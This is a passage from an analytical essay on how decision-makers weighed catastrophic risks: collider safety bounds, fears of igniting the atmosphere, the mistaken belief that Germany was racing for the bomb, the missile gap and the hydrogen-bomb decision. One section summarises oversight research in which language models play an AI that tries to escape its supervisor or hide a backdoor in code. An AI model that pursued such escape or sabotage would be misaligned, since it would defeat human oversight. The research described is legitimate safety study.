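The collider figures are upper bounds on a risk that Kent accepts may be exactly zero, whereas the number attributed to Compton was supposedly a risk he was willing to take. Kent objected that physicists had presented the collider bounds to the public as sufficient reassurance on their own. He argued that no government would authorise an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He derived his own limit from British rules on nuclear waste, which allow at most a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing about five people. Extending the same standard to the whole population gives a yearly limit of about one in 10¹⁵.

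Alvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN physicists, called multiplying the probability by the world's population "absurd". A better reply to Kent is that a limit based on deaths alone ignores the benefits of physics. Kent partly concedes this, but says the laboratory should then have defended the risk as worth taking instead of calling it negligible.

Kent's criticism led the Brookhaven panel to revise its report but did not change the collider's schedule. The panel had first said that upper limits on the risk as high as about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". In the revised version, Jaffe and colleagues omit the phrase and decline to say what risk would be acceptable, but still see no reason to delay. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so its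 survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected estimate was still reassuring, at less than one in 10¹² per year, but the collider had been running on a flawed argument, a possibility that Ord and colleagues' formula accounts for. Kent's companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, similarly calls even a one-in-a-million chance of error "alarmingly high" when the whole world could be lost.

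### Did the fear hold anyone back?

The American physicists consulted one another and did calculations, but there is no sign that this delayed the bomb. Bethe recalled that he looked at the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and that Oppenheimer agreed after returning from seeing Compton. Bethe said in a 1982 interview that he would not have bothered to make the trip. If his memory was accurate, the theorists' alarm had largely passed within days or weeks.

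Officials took longer than the physicists to stop worrying that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. One of the scientists complained that the danger "somehow got into a document that went to Washington", where people would occasionally notice it and send the question back for the physicists to answer again. Before Trinity, Enrico Fermi took bets on whether the test would set the air on fire, which Bethe understood as a joke to relieve the tension. Bethe himself worried that the initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction, would fail.

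Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject after his exchange with Dudley and played down the doubts of 1945. Teller's request to Breit supports this a little, since it shows that someone still thought the question worth checking in 1951. But the hydrogen bomb test went ahead the next year, and there is no record that Teller had said what result would stop it.

None of this shows that the Americans would have continued in the face of a real danger. The calculations reassured them, so they never had to decide whether to give up the bomb while believing that Germany might build one.

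Albert Speer's memoir seems to offer a German case in which fear did more to restrain development. In Speer's account, Heisenberg left open whether scientists could keep a chain reaction under control "with absolute certainty". This fear differed from Teller's, because Speer was asking about fission, which needs uranium or something like it and cannot spread through ordinary rock or air. Heisenberg's hesitation is also easy to explain without a fear of the world ending. Nobody had yet run a reactor, and a careful physicist would not have promised a minister absolute certainty about one.

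Speer reported that Hitler, besides being displeased, occasionally joked about scientists setting the globe on fire. Hitler may still have feared the danger, but the jokes hardly suggest that he made a decision about it. The memoir also came out 11 years after Buck had made the American version of the story public, which may have affected what Speer remembered or chose to include. His account is reasonable evidence that the subject came up, but very weak evidence that fear restrained the German programme, which had practical reasons for not attempting a bomb.

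### The "Compton constant"

Tegmark later moved from colliders to AI. He and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the name "Compton constant" for the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligence. Their 2025 paper examines scalable oversight, a way of keeping control in which a weaker but trusted AI supervises a stronger one. Once the supervisor had checked a slightly stronger system, that system would supervise the next, and so on.

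Engels and colleagues had language models play four games. One side, the Guard, tries to catch or contain the other, called Houdini. In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard inspects it. In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company. Mafia involves finding a secret killer among the players, and in Debate a judge has to decide which of two debaters is right. The results gave each model an Elo rating for each role, as in chess:

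probability that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

A Guard rated 400 points below Houdini in a game should therefore win one time in 11. But skill in a game may not rise at the same rate as general ability, so Engels and colleagues plotted the game ratings against each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. They fitted lines to the points and used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the strongest system were 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. With the best number of intermediate steps, the estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent in Debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames.

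These results explain the 90 per cent chance of danger from highly advanced AI that PC Gamer, citing the Guardian, attributed to Tegmark. That figure matches the failure rates in two of the four games and is close to the rate in a third. In Debate the failure rate is 48 per cent, about the same as if the judge had guessed.

Inferring a 90 per cent chance of losing control from a game requires several assumptions. The stronger AI must be trying to escape, which the models did because the researchers told them to. The gap must be about 400 points; a wider one generally lowers the success rate further. The fitted lines must continue beyond the models tested, and each step of oversight must succeed or fail independently of the others. One lost game must also mean a permanent loss of control, with no other safeguard in place. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simplified and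 hope that more realistic ones will eventually yield an estimate of the constant.

If each attempt carried a three-in-a-million risk of losing control, it would take about 231,000 attempts for the chance of having lost control to reach one half. If the risk were 90 per cent, the chance would exceed one half on the first attempt.

There is no agreed method for estimating the risk from AI more reliably. The Los Alamos physicists could compare energy gained with energy lost, using physics they had tested elsewhere. AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence and no experience of a system more capable than all humans. Companies may not even use the oversight method that Engels and colleagues modelled. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. Estimates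 of the probability of catastrophe collected by AI Impacts range from about 1 per cent to near certainty. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) still defends using such expert judgements, because people who must make a decision have no better evidence.

Ord and colleagues' correction affects estimates this large differently. Adding a small chance of error to an estimate of 10 per cent barely changes it, and doubt about an estimate near 100 per cent tends to lower it. The disagreement over AI is therefore mostly about which model to believe.

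Tegmark wants the companies building superintelligence to calculate the constant. They would still need a threshold to compare the result with, and Kent advised agreeing on one well in advance, with help from experts who have no stake in the project. Few people have proposed a threshold for AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has written that his own "might be as high as" 2 per cent, if the reward were the answers to humanity's greatest questions. That is more than 6,000 times the limit Buck attributed to Compton. With about eight billion people alive, a 2 per cent risk of extinction means 160 million expected deaths.

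## Races that one side was running alone

The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere in 1942 kept working partly because they thought Germany might otherwise get the bomb first. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full bomb programme, and for the next three years the Americans raced a rival that had dropped out. They did not find this out until late 1944. In the late 1950s American planners made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles, which they discovered in 1961. In both cases, nearly everyone carried on even after learning that the belief behind the race was false.

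### The race with Germany

In a letter to Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939, Einstein warned that he believed the German government was supporting research that could lead to a uranium bomb. According to Gosling, Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt, did not discuss the letter with the president until 11 October, and Szilard and his colleagues thought the delay meant that Roosevelt did not take the threat seriously. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and wondered where the money would come from. Sachs won him over at breakfast the next morning, and within about a week Roosevelt had set up a committee to study uranium.

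Einstein was right about the German research. Park, Robertson and colleagues (2026) write in *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment* that two German agencies had each gathered physicists to study fission in April 1939. The German military took over the work when war broke out that September, almost three years before the US Army set up its counterpart. Until 1942, the Americans mostly thought they were catching up.

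Neither country was hurrying yet. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argues in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) that the United States did very little until 1941, when an Australian scientist crossed the Atlantic to press his American colleagues to act and promised that Britain would share its research. Roosevelt approved a serious programme that October. In its most expensive year, the programme cost 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product.

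The Germans considered a programme on this scale and rejected it. Belfield gives three reasons. Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany's arms factories needed its scarce raw materials and workers. The third reason, Heisenberg's uncertain answer to Speer, probably mattered much less.

Germany's lag at the end of the war is clearer now than it was for most of the past 80 years. In 1947 Heisenberg wrote in Nature that his last reactor experiment, B8, in April 1945, had needed only a little more uranium to sustain a chain reaction. A working reactor would have brought Germany closer to a bomb, because reactors produce plutonium. B8 consisted of 664 uranium cubes hanging in heavy water, which slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily.

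Park and colleagues built a computer model of B8 from wartime records and measurements of surviving cubes. They tested it against Heisenberg's 1945 measurement of how much the uranium multiplied the neutrons. He had found a factor of 6.7, and the model gave about 6.5. According to the model, each generation of neutrons in B8 was 94 per cent as large as the one before, so any chain reaction would have died out. Sustaining one would have taken about twice the uranium and 2.2 times the heavy water that Heisenberg had, more of each than Germany possessed.

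Allied sabotage contributed to the shortage. In 1944 Norwegian commandos sank 679 kilograms of heavy water on its way to Germany. But the calculation implies that B8 needed roughly 3,300 kilograms, and Europe's only heavy-water plant made 2,840 during the entire war, so the sinking alone does not account for the failure. Graphite, which the Americans used instead, would not have worked for the Germans either, because they made theirs from coal. This left it with too much boron, which absorbs neutrons.

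Park and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built a reactor during the war, but their calculation shows only that it could not have built one from the materials it had after its leaders decided in 1942 to put their resources elsewhere. It is harder to know what a German crash programme might have produced.

### One resignation

Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the armies into Europe, found that Germany was not close to building a bomb. Soon afterwards, the scientists at Los Alamos picked up their pace and began working six-day weeks, according to the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Day After Trinity*, the transcript of a documentary film. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021), by a Los Alamos historian, describes a rehearsal for the Trinity test in which the laboratory exploded 100 tons of TNT in the desert on 7 May 1945, about nine hours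 after Germany surrendered.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked with the British team, was the only scientist to resign over the news about Germany. He explained why in a 1985 essay, *Leaving the bomb project*, part of which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has reprinted as *Rotblat Account*. He had joined because he believed that only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using a bomb. At a dinner in March 1944, he heard General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Writing 41 years later, Rotblat did not vouch for the exact words, but he remembered feeling that this betrayed an ally whose soldiers were dying by the thousand every day.

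In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat said he had stayed at first because he could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut. He changed his mind partly because he learned near the end of 1944 that Germany had given up on the bomb. He had also noticed how long it was taking the Americans, despite all their resources, and concluded that the Germans were unlikely to have got there first. Anyone at Los Alamos could have noticed the Americans' slow progress without secret intelligence.

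When Rotblat asked to go, the laboratory's intelligence chief produced a thick file of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that conversations in the file had been made up, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and James Chadwick, who led the British team, agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

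Rotblat's departure is fairly good evidence that learning the truth about a rival can change what a person does. He joined the project because he feared a German bomb, and he left when he no longer did. But the reason he gave at the time was his wife, who really was in Poland, so the evidence for his true motive is mainly what he said later. He then switched to medical physics and spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons, which supports his later account. His absence made no noticeable difference to the project, which employed thousands of people at Los Alamos alone.

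Rotblat asked colleagues why they had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity. They wanted to see whether their predictions would come true, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

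Other people at Los Alamos remembered hardly thinking about whether to continue after Germany's defeat. Richard Feynman, then a young theorist there, said in a 1981 BBC interview, published as *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, that he had started because of the German danger but that it never occurred to him to reconsider when Germany was defeated. He called his failure to reconsider immoral. Robert Wilson, an experimental physicist, said in the documentary that he could not understand why he had not walked away, and that he and his colleagues had behaved like automatons. Frank Oppenheimer, Robert Oppenheimer's brother, said that nobody slowed down when Germany surrendered because "the machinery had caught us in its trap".

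Wilson's other memories suggest that people did stop to think. He organised a meeting on the bomb's effect on civilisation, although Robert Oppenheimer tried to talk him out of it, and between 30 and 50 people came and discussed whether to continue the work. Oppenheimer argued that the world ought to know about atomic bombs while it was setting up the United Nations. By Wilson's account, everyone accepted this in place of the reason they had lost for building the bomb, and agreed to go back to the laboratory and work as hard as possible.

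The government too had new reasons to continue the project after the German danger ended. Carr writes that officials wanted Truman to know whether he had a working bomb before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945, and that this helped set the timetable for the Trinity test. If Rotblat remembered Groves correctly, the general was already thinking about the Soviet Union more than a year earlier.

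The strongest collective protest came from the Chicago laboratory. In June 1945, a committee under the physicist James Franck sent a report to the secretary of war. Rotblat writes in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001) that the committee appealed to the government not to use the bomb against civilians and called for international control of nuclear energy. In July, Szilard followed with a petition that 70 scientists signed. They wanted Truman to decide personally, and to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender. They reminded him that the project had begun as a defence against Germany. Belfield writes that James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept the petition from reaching Truman.

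The Chicago scientists feared the weapon they had helped to make. Szilard's petition warned that rival nuclear powers would leave every city in danger of sudden destruction. But the requests were about how the government would use a finished bomb and what would happen after the war, and neither document asked Los Alamos to stop building it. By then the bomb was almost ready, so scientists could only hope to influence how it was used and controlled.

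### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour. The Soviet Union tested one successfully in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In November a committee of American experts warned in the Gaither Report that the United States was falling behind. The United States did not test an ICBM successfully until November 1958.

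Daniel Ellsberg joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, around this time. In passages that Belfield quotes, Ellsberg recalled that the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs almost certainly by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959 with a crash effort. They expected thousands later in the decade. Several hundred missiles could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. The Soviet Union might then have attacked without fear of retaliation, or used the threat to get its way. Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks in his first summer. He also declined to join RAND's generous pension plan because he did not expect to live long enough to collect a pension.

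In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of operational Soviet ICBMs at four, all at one site. The United States had about 40. Ellsberg thought the discrepancy was too large to be a counting error alone. He reasoned that if the Soviet leaders had been planning a surprise attack, they would have built missiles while they were ahead, but they had not tried. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing when he claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American analysts had overestimated the Soviet arsenal and misread Soviet intentions.

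There had been a similar scare a few years earlier. Between 1954 and 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers.

| Supposed race | What Americans expected | What the rival had | What the United States built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | A German bomb during the war | No full bomb programme and no working reactor | Three bombs by August 1945 |
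| Bombers, 1954–57 | Hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers | 30 M-4 bombers in 1956, with 93 ever made | More than 2,500 bombers |
| ICBMs, 1958–61 | Several hundred by 1960 or 1961 | Four | About 40 |

Like Alsos, the discovery about missiles did little to change American policy. Belfield notes that the United States did not slow its ICBM programme between 1960 and 1962. One reason was that the government classified the estimate above Top Secret, so many people who had worked on the problem never saw it. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, signalled in a speech that the United States knew it was ahead. Belfield suggests that Khrushchev felt humiliated and answered with the Tsar Bomba test. But the test came only nine days after the speech, and the Soviet government could hardly have prepared the largest nuclear test in history in that time.

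### Do mistaken races speed up dangerous technology?

Belfield draws a general warning from the two cases. In each, experts wrongly believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy, so they urged the government to start a crash programme and then staffed it. Without them the programme would have started later or not at all. He concludes that, since nobody else was hurrying, the main effect was to bring a dangerous technology into the world sooner. He wrote the essay for people who may one day believe they are racing a Chinese AI project.

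The fear of Germany was reasonable when it began, though nobody seriously disputes that the experts were mistaken by 1944 or 1961. German chemists had discovered fission, Germany had a research programme first, and Hitler was conquering Europe. Seaborg, a chemist who served on Franck's committee, said in an interview that people who call the bomb a mistake did not live through the time when its makers thought they were losing to Hitler. Belfield accepts most of this. He says the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew, and blames them more for continuing. He also calls Einstein's letter a "tragedy", which therefore seems too strong. Any culpable mistake was made between late 1944 and August 1945.

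Belfield's claim that experts made the difference is easier to defend for the start of the project than for the end. Several governments considered building the bomb during the war and decided it would cost too much and arrive too late. If scientists had not lobbied in 1939 and 1941, the American government might well have reached the same conclusion. By 1944, though, the factories existed and the army was in charge. A mass resignation might still have stopped the work, but nobody tried to organise one.

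It is much harder to say how long the bomb would otherwise have taken. Belfield thinks the wartime project may have brought it forward by about a decade, since no president could easily have justified the expense in peacetime. Teller took the opposite view in an interview, saying that Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, had already made great progress, and that the work at Los Alamos ensured that the United States would be first. But he also said that the Soviets caught up within four years of the American success, which had shown that a bomb was possible. The American bomb was therefore partly responsible for the speed of the Soviet one. Espionage also sped up the Soviet project. Belfield thinks the Soviets could not have caught up so fast without it, and Carr counts four spies at Los Alamos alone.

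Gosling writes that the Soviet project was becoming more active as the war ended, and Britain later built its own bomb. Some country would probably have produced one by the 1950s even if the United States had not. A delay of a few years therefore seems more likely than a delay of a decade, though this is a guess.

Belfield writes that the American effort advanced the arrival of ICBMs by about five years. But fear of a missile gap cannot have caused their invention, because the Soviet Union tested its first ICBM before the Gaither committee reported. That fear plausibly made the United States deploy missiles sooner and in larger numbers, which may have pushed the Soviets to build more of their own.

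Belfield also assumes that developing the bomb earlier was worse than developing it later. He speculates that governments might have agreed to control nuclear weapons if the weapons had first appeared after Stalin's death in March 1953. That is possible, but if the United States had waited, Stalin might have got the bomb first. A full account would also have to include the war with Japan, which many people believe the bomb shortened, although historians disagree about how much it contributed to the surrender.

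The most general objection is to the choice of cases, because American intelligence also underestimated rivals. Belfield notes that the United States expected the Soviets to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but they tested one in August 1949. One reader complained that he mentions such errors briefly and then draws his lessons without taking them into account. Belfield replied that he had not tried to find out which kind of mistake is more common. He had wanted to give people a memorable example so that they would ask whether they were really in a race before joining one. He suspects that overestimates are more frequent, because fearful planners assume the worst and arms makers profit from alarm. His other examples include a secret Soviet biological weapons programme, based partly on the false belief that the Americans were cheating on a treaty. But examples alone cannot establish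 how often planners are wrong in each direction.

### What information about a rival can change

Information would have been most useful before the United States committed itself. If the Americans had known in June 1942 that Germany was giving up, they would have needed another reason to build the enormous factories they were about to start. By the time Alsos reported, the United States had spent most of the money and was less than a year from having the bomb. The missile estimate also came late, about three years after the most alarming forecasts.

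The absence of a rival project is also harder to establish than the size of one. Analysts could count what was at a missile site from a photograph, but no photograph could show that Germany had no bomb project, which is why Rotblat kept working while he thought the Germans might find a shortcut. A party that greatly fears losing will continue even when it thinks the rival is probably not racing. If it believes that losing would be 100 times as bad as racing for nothing, it has reason to race until the chance of a real rival falls below about 1 per cent, and intelligence is seldom good enough to establish that.

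Even knowing for certain that the other side is not racing only removes a reason to hurry, without giving anyone a reason to stop. Rotblat had a reason to stop, because he thought that building the bomb was acceptable only as a defence against Hitler. Most of his colleagues had other motives, and so did their government. Similarly, when Ellsberg discovered that the United States was ten times ahead, he questioned the whole purpose of his work, but an official who wanted a large lead would have welcomed the same figures.

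Accurate information can also speed up a race. American officials who expected no Soviet bomb until the mid-1950s felt they had time. If they had known in 1946 how soon it would come, they would probably have hurried more.

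## The hydrogen bomb and the argument that the rival will build it anyway

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after Trinity. Most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years. According to the physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), many officials and members of Congress had forgotten this estimate or never heard it, and the test astonished them. Some wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. The government's scientific advisers opposed it, partly because they thought it endangered humanity. President Truman overruled them because he believed the Soviet Union could build one too.

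### Four months of secret debate

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the debate in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. On 5 October 1949 Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an effort on the Super comparable, if necessary, to the one that had produced the first atomic bombs. By mid-October his allies included Teller, two other well-known physicists and Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy. A memorandum to Truman, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*, warned that several scientists had "become missionaries for the project" and that McMahon was about to convene his committee.

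Robert Oppenheimer now chaired the General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers who advised the Commission. On 21 October he wrote about the Super to another member, James Conant, the president of Harvard. Oppenheimer doubted that "the miserable thing" would work or could be carried to a target except by ox cart. Even so, he thought it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". He worried that Congress and the military had seized on it as the way to save the country. The letter appears in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the transcript of his 1954 security hearing edited by Polenberg (2002).

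Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949. Their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) recommended studying how to make more fissile material, working harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield, and testing "boosters", in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient. None of the eight would endorse a high-priority programme for the Super. They gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once designers had solved the problem of igniting it, only the difficulty of carrying it would limit its power, since deuterium was cheap and they could always add more.

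The eight disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted it to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They wrote in an annex that the "extreme dangers to mankind" wholly outweighed any military advantage. They feared that radioactivity from even a few such bombs might have global effects, and that the Super could become a weapon of genocide. In a separate annex, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted American restraint to depend on the Soviet response. Both groups feared fallout and the weapon's use in war, but neither listed atmospheric ignition among the dangers.

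The five commissioners split three to two against the crash programme, with their chairman, David Lilienthal, in the majority. Truman then asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not understand why they thought an American example might restrain Stalin. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent Truman a paper through Johnson, and by 19 January Truman had decided that the paper "made good sense". History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* reports that Truman complained of being "blitzed" by the military, though he seems to have had little doubt about what he would decide.

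On 31 January 1950, the three advisers gave Truman their recommendation in a seven-minute meeting. Truman reportedly asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. This account comes from Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who was not there but probably heard it from Acheson almost immediately. In public, Truman said only that the Commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum. Foster, the acting defence secretary, later recalled in a memorandum in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that Truman's letter to Lilienthal also ordered work on the means of delivering the bomb to begin at the same time. In early March, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

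### The futility argument

Teller had stated the argument that prevailed in 1950 more than four years earlier. In a letter to Fermi of October 1945, which Galison and Bernstein, in *In any light*, quote, he wrote that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it". The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The rival can build the weapon.
2. The rival will build it whatever we do.
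3. Having it second is much worse than having it first.
4. Therefore, restraint costs us something and prevents nothing.

Truman asked about the first premise. The Joint Chiefs argued the other two in their paper. They called it "intolerable" for the Soviets to have the weapon if the United States did not, and they stated that an American decision to hold back would not stop others from developing it.

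The danger to humanity is not part of the argument. Someone can agree with everything Fermi and Rabi wrote about the weapon, accept the three premises, and conclude that the United States should build it, because on these premises the danger will exist anyway. An opponent could not have answered the Joint Chiefs by describing the danger more vividly, and had to reject a premise instead.

The second premise requires that American restraint would not make a Soviet hydrogen bomb any less likely, which is a stronger claim than that the Soviets would probably build one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a Soviet bomb was 95 per cent if the United States built one and 75 per cent if it did not. A Soviet bomb would be likely either way, but restraint would prevent it in a fifth of cases. Restraint might also delay the weapon. Teller conceded in the same letter that scientists could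 "retard its completion by some years".

### Could the Soviet Union build it?

In January 1950, nobody knew whether anyone could build a hydrogen bomb. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954), Bethe said that there had been no clear technical programme to follow when Truman made his decision. New calculations at Los Alamos then showed that even the optimism of autumn 1949 had a very shaky basis. The men who nodded when Truman asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb knew that Soviet physicists had just built an atomic bomb, but they could only guess about the hydrogen bomb.

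In the spring of 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam devised the two-stage design, in which a small fission explosion could ignite any amount of fusion fuel. Its first test, Mike, yielded 10 megatons. The Soviet Union tested its own version in November 1955, so the argument's first premise, that the rival would build the bomb, turned out to be true.

But a rival's ability depends partly on what the leader reveals. York thought that the Mike test gave the Soviet designers a powerful stimulus, because they learned from it that a much better design than their own existed. Its radioactive debris may also have contained clues to that design, although Soviet scientists later claimed to have bungled the analysis. If York was right, the American programme helped the Soviet Union gain the ability that the argument for the programme had assumed.

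### Would it have built one anyway?

Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb began before the American debate. AIP's *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* dates the decisive step for the young physicist Andrei Sakharov to June 1948, when his mentor Igor Tamm received orders to help study whether such a weapon was feasible. Tamm formed a group that included Sakharov. Truman's decision came 19 months later, so it cannot have started the Soviet effort.

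The Soviet leaders were nevertheless reacting to what they believed about the United States. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for them at Los Alamos, sent them an account of American ideas for the Super. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, the account was so elaborate that they took it as proof of an intensive American effort and ordered a second team of theorists to join the first. But York writes that American work on the Super had never had a very high priority. In 1948 the Soviet government overestimated its rival's effort, much as the Americans had when they raced a German bomb project that hardly existed.

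Sakharov thought Soviet leaders would have continued work on the hydrogen bomb even if the United States had renounced it, temporarily or permanently. In a passage quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he wrote that they would have taken any such renunciation as either "a clever feint" or stupidity. They would have carried on to avoid the trap in the first case and to exploit the American mistake in the second.

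His opinion deserves considerable weight because he worked inside the programme and later became one of the Soviet government's most famous critics, so he had no wish to excuse it. But in 1950 he was a junior scientist who did not advise Stalin. AIP's *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* also says that he remained convinced all his life that his weapons work had been necessary. He would have found that harder to believe if he had thought American restraint might have made the work unnecessary.

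Other evidence supports this. Bundy found no sign that Stalin or his scientists hesitated. *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), by the historian David Holloway, treats the hydrogen bomb as a natural next step for the Soviet leadership after the atomic bomb. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that he had interviewed Sakharov and Yulii Khariton, Oppenheimer's Soviet counterpart. The American committee recommended against the hydrogen bomb, but no group of Soviet advisers is known to have done so.

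The claim that American actions could not have affected the timing is weaker. In February 1950, less than a month after Truman's announcement, the Soviet government ordered the development of a full-scale device based on Sakharov's design, with a target date of 1954. The announcement may well have hurried a programme already under way. At his hearing, Oppenheimer said that he and his colleagues had always known the Soviets might go ahead regardless, but had thought on the whole that American restraint would make both an attempt and its success less likely. He believed that the Manhattan Project had hastened the Soviet atomic bomb in the same way.

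That is a reasonable argument for delay, but a very weak one for thinking that Stalin might have refrained altogether. Bundy, who later became Oppenheimer's friend, says that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for believing this. The second premise is probably true if it means only that the Soviet Union would have tried to build the weapon.

### How bad would second place have been?

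York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concentrated on the third premise. He assumed that the United States had followed all of the committee's advice, including to improve fission weapons, and that the Soviet Union had ignored the American example. He then worked out two alternative histories, which differ only in when the Soviets would have tested a bomb of several megatons.

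| Test | Actual date | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| King, an American fission bomb of 500 kilotons | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
| "Joe 4", a Soviet bomb using some fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American multimegaton bomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
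| First Soviet multimegaton bomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

Joe 4 was the American name for the test of Sakharov's "layer cake" design, which used a large amount of fissile material to burn a fairly small amount of fusion fuel. The test yielded 400 kilotons, according to the Russian website sakharov.space, somewhat less than King. The layer cake could not be scaled up to many megatons, as Teller and Ulam's design could.

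In York's alternatives, the Americans would have detected Joe 4, recognised that it involved fusion, and begun their own crash programme. If that programme had taken as long as the real one, it would have produced a bomb like Mike by April 1956. York thought it would have gone a little faster, because electronic computers had improved greatly by 1953 and the booster tests would have provided data on fusion.

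In the worst case, the Soviet Union would have been first by about five months. York did not think such a lead would have mattered, because it usually takes several years to get from a successful test to a large number of weapons, and the United States had more production capacity. In 1955 the United States had roughly 3,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 200.

The advisers had already pointed out in 1949 that a large stock of atomic bombs could retaliate about as effectively as a Super. They estimated that a weapon with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb would devastate only 20 to 100 times the area. The distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows roughly as the cube root of its energy, so the area grows roughly as the energy to the power of two-thirds. A bomb 1,000 times as powerful would therefore destroy about 100 times the area, and a hundred atomic bombs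 could do about the same if enough aircraft reached their targets.

Strauss rejected this kind of reasoning. He wrote that there was no reason to think the United States would have had time to catch up if it had waited for a Soviet test. Bundy calls this "almost surely nonsense" and accepts York's technical case. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) also undermines the common belief that the Soviets were barely ten months behind. The gap between tests of corresponding designs was three years. The ten-month figure compares Mike with Joe 4, a different type of device.

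York's dates are still less certain than they look, because nobody can predict when an invention will come. By York's own account, Teller and Ulam had their idea during the final calculations for George, a fusion experiment that the Americans planned in response to the first Soviet atomic test. Without the crash programme there would have been no George in 1951, and the idea might have come years later or occurred to a Soviet physicist first. York, writing 25 years afterwards, also knew that the Soviets had spent several years on a dead-end design, which Truman could not have known in advance. But the American stock of fission weapons would have deterred an attack even if the Soviets had led for two or three years, so these objections weaken York's timetable more than his conclusion.

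Bundy's own objection is political. He argues that no president could have escaped very heavy damage if he had stayed out of the race and the Soviets had then appeared to break through. Joe 4 would have looked like a breakthrough. The Soviet leader, Georgi Malenkov, hailed the test, and sakharov.space still presents it as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb and says it put the country ahead in the arms race. In York's alternatives, the United States would have had only a fission bomb of about the same size to set against it. Second place might therefore have been disastrous for a president without being very dangerous for the country. That helps explain Truman's choice, but it is a poor justification for risking humanity's future.

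York thought that, in the best case, a delay would have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and they might have agreed to limit the weapon. He put the chance of this at much less than even, but thought the possible benefit was large enough to justify a small risk.

### A pledge without inspectors

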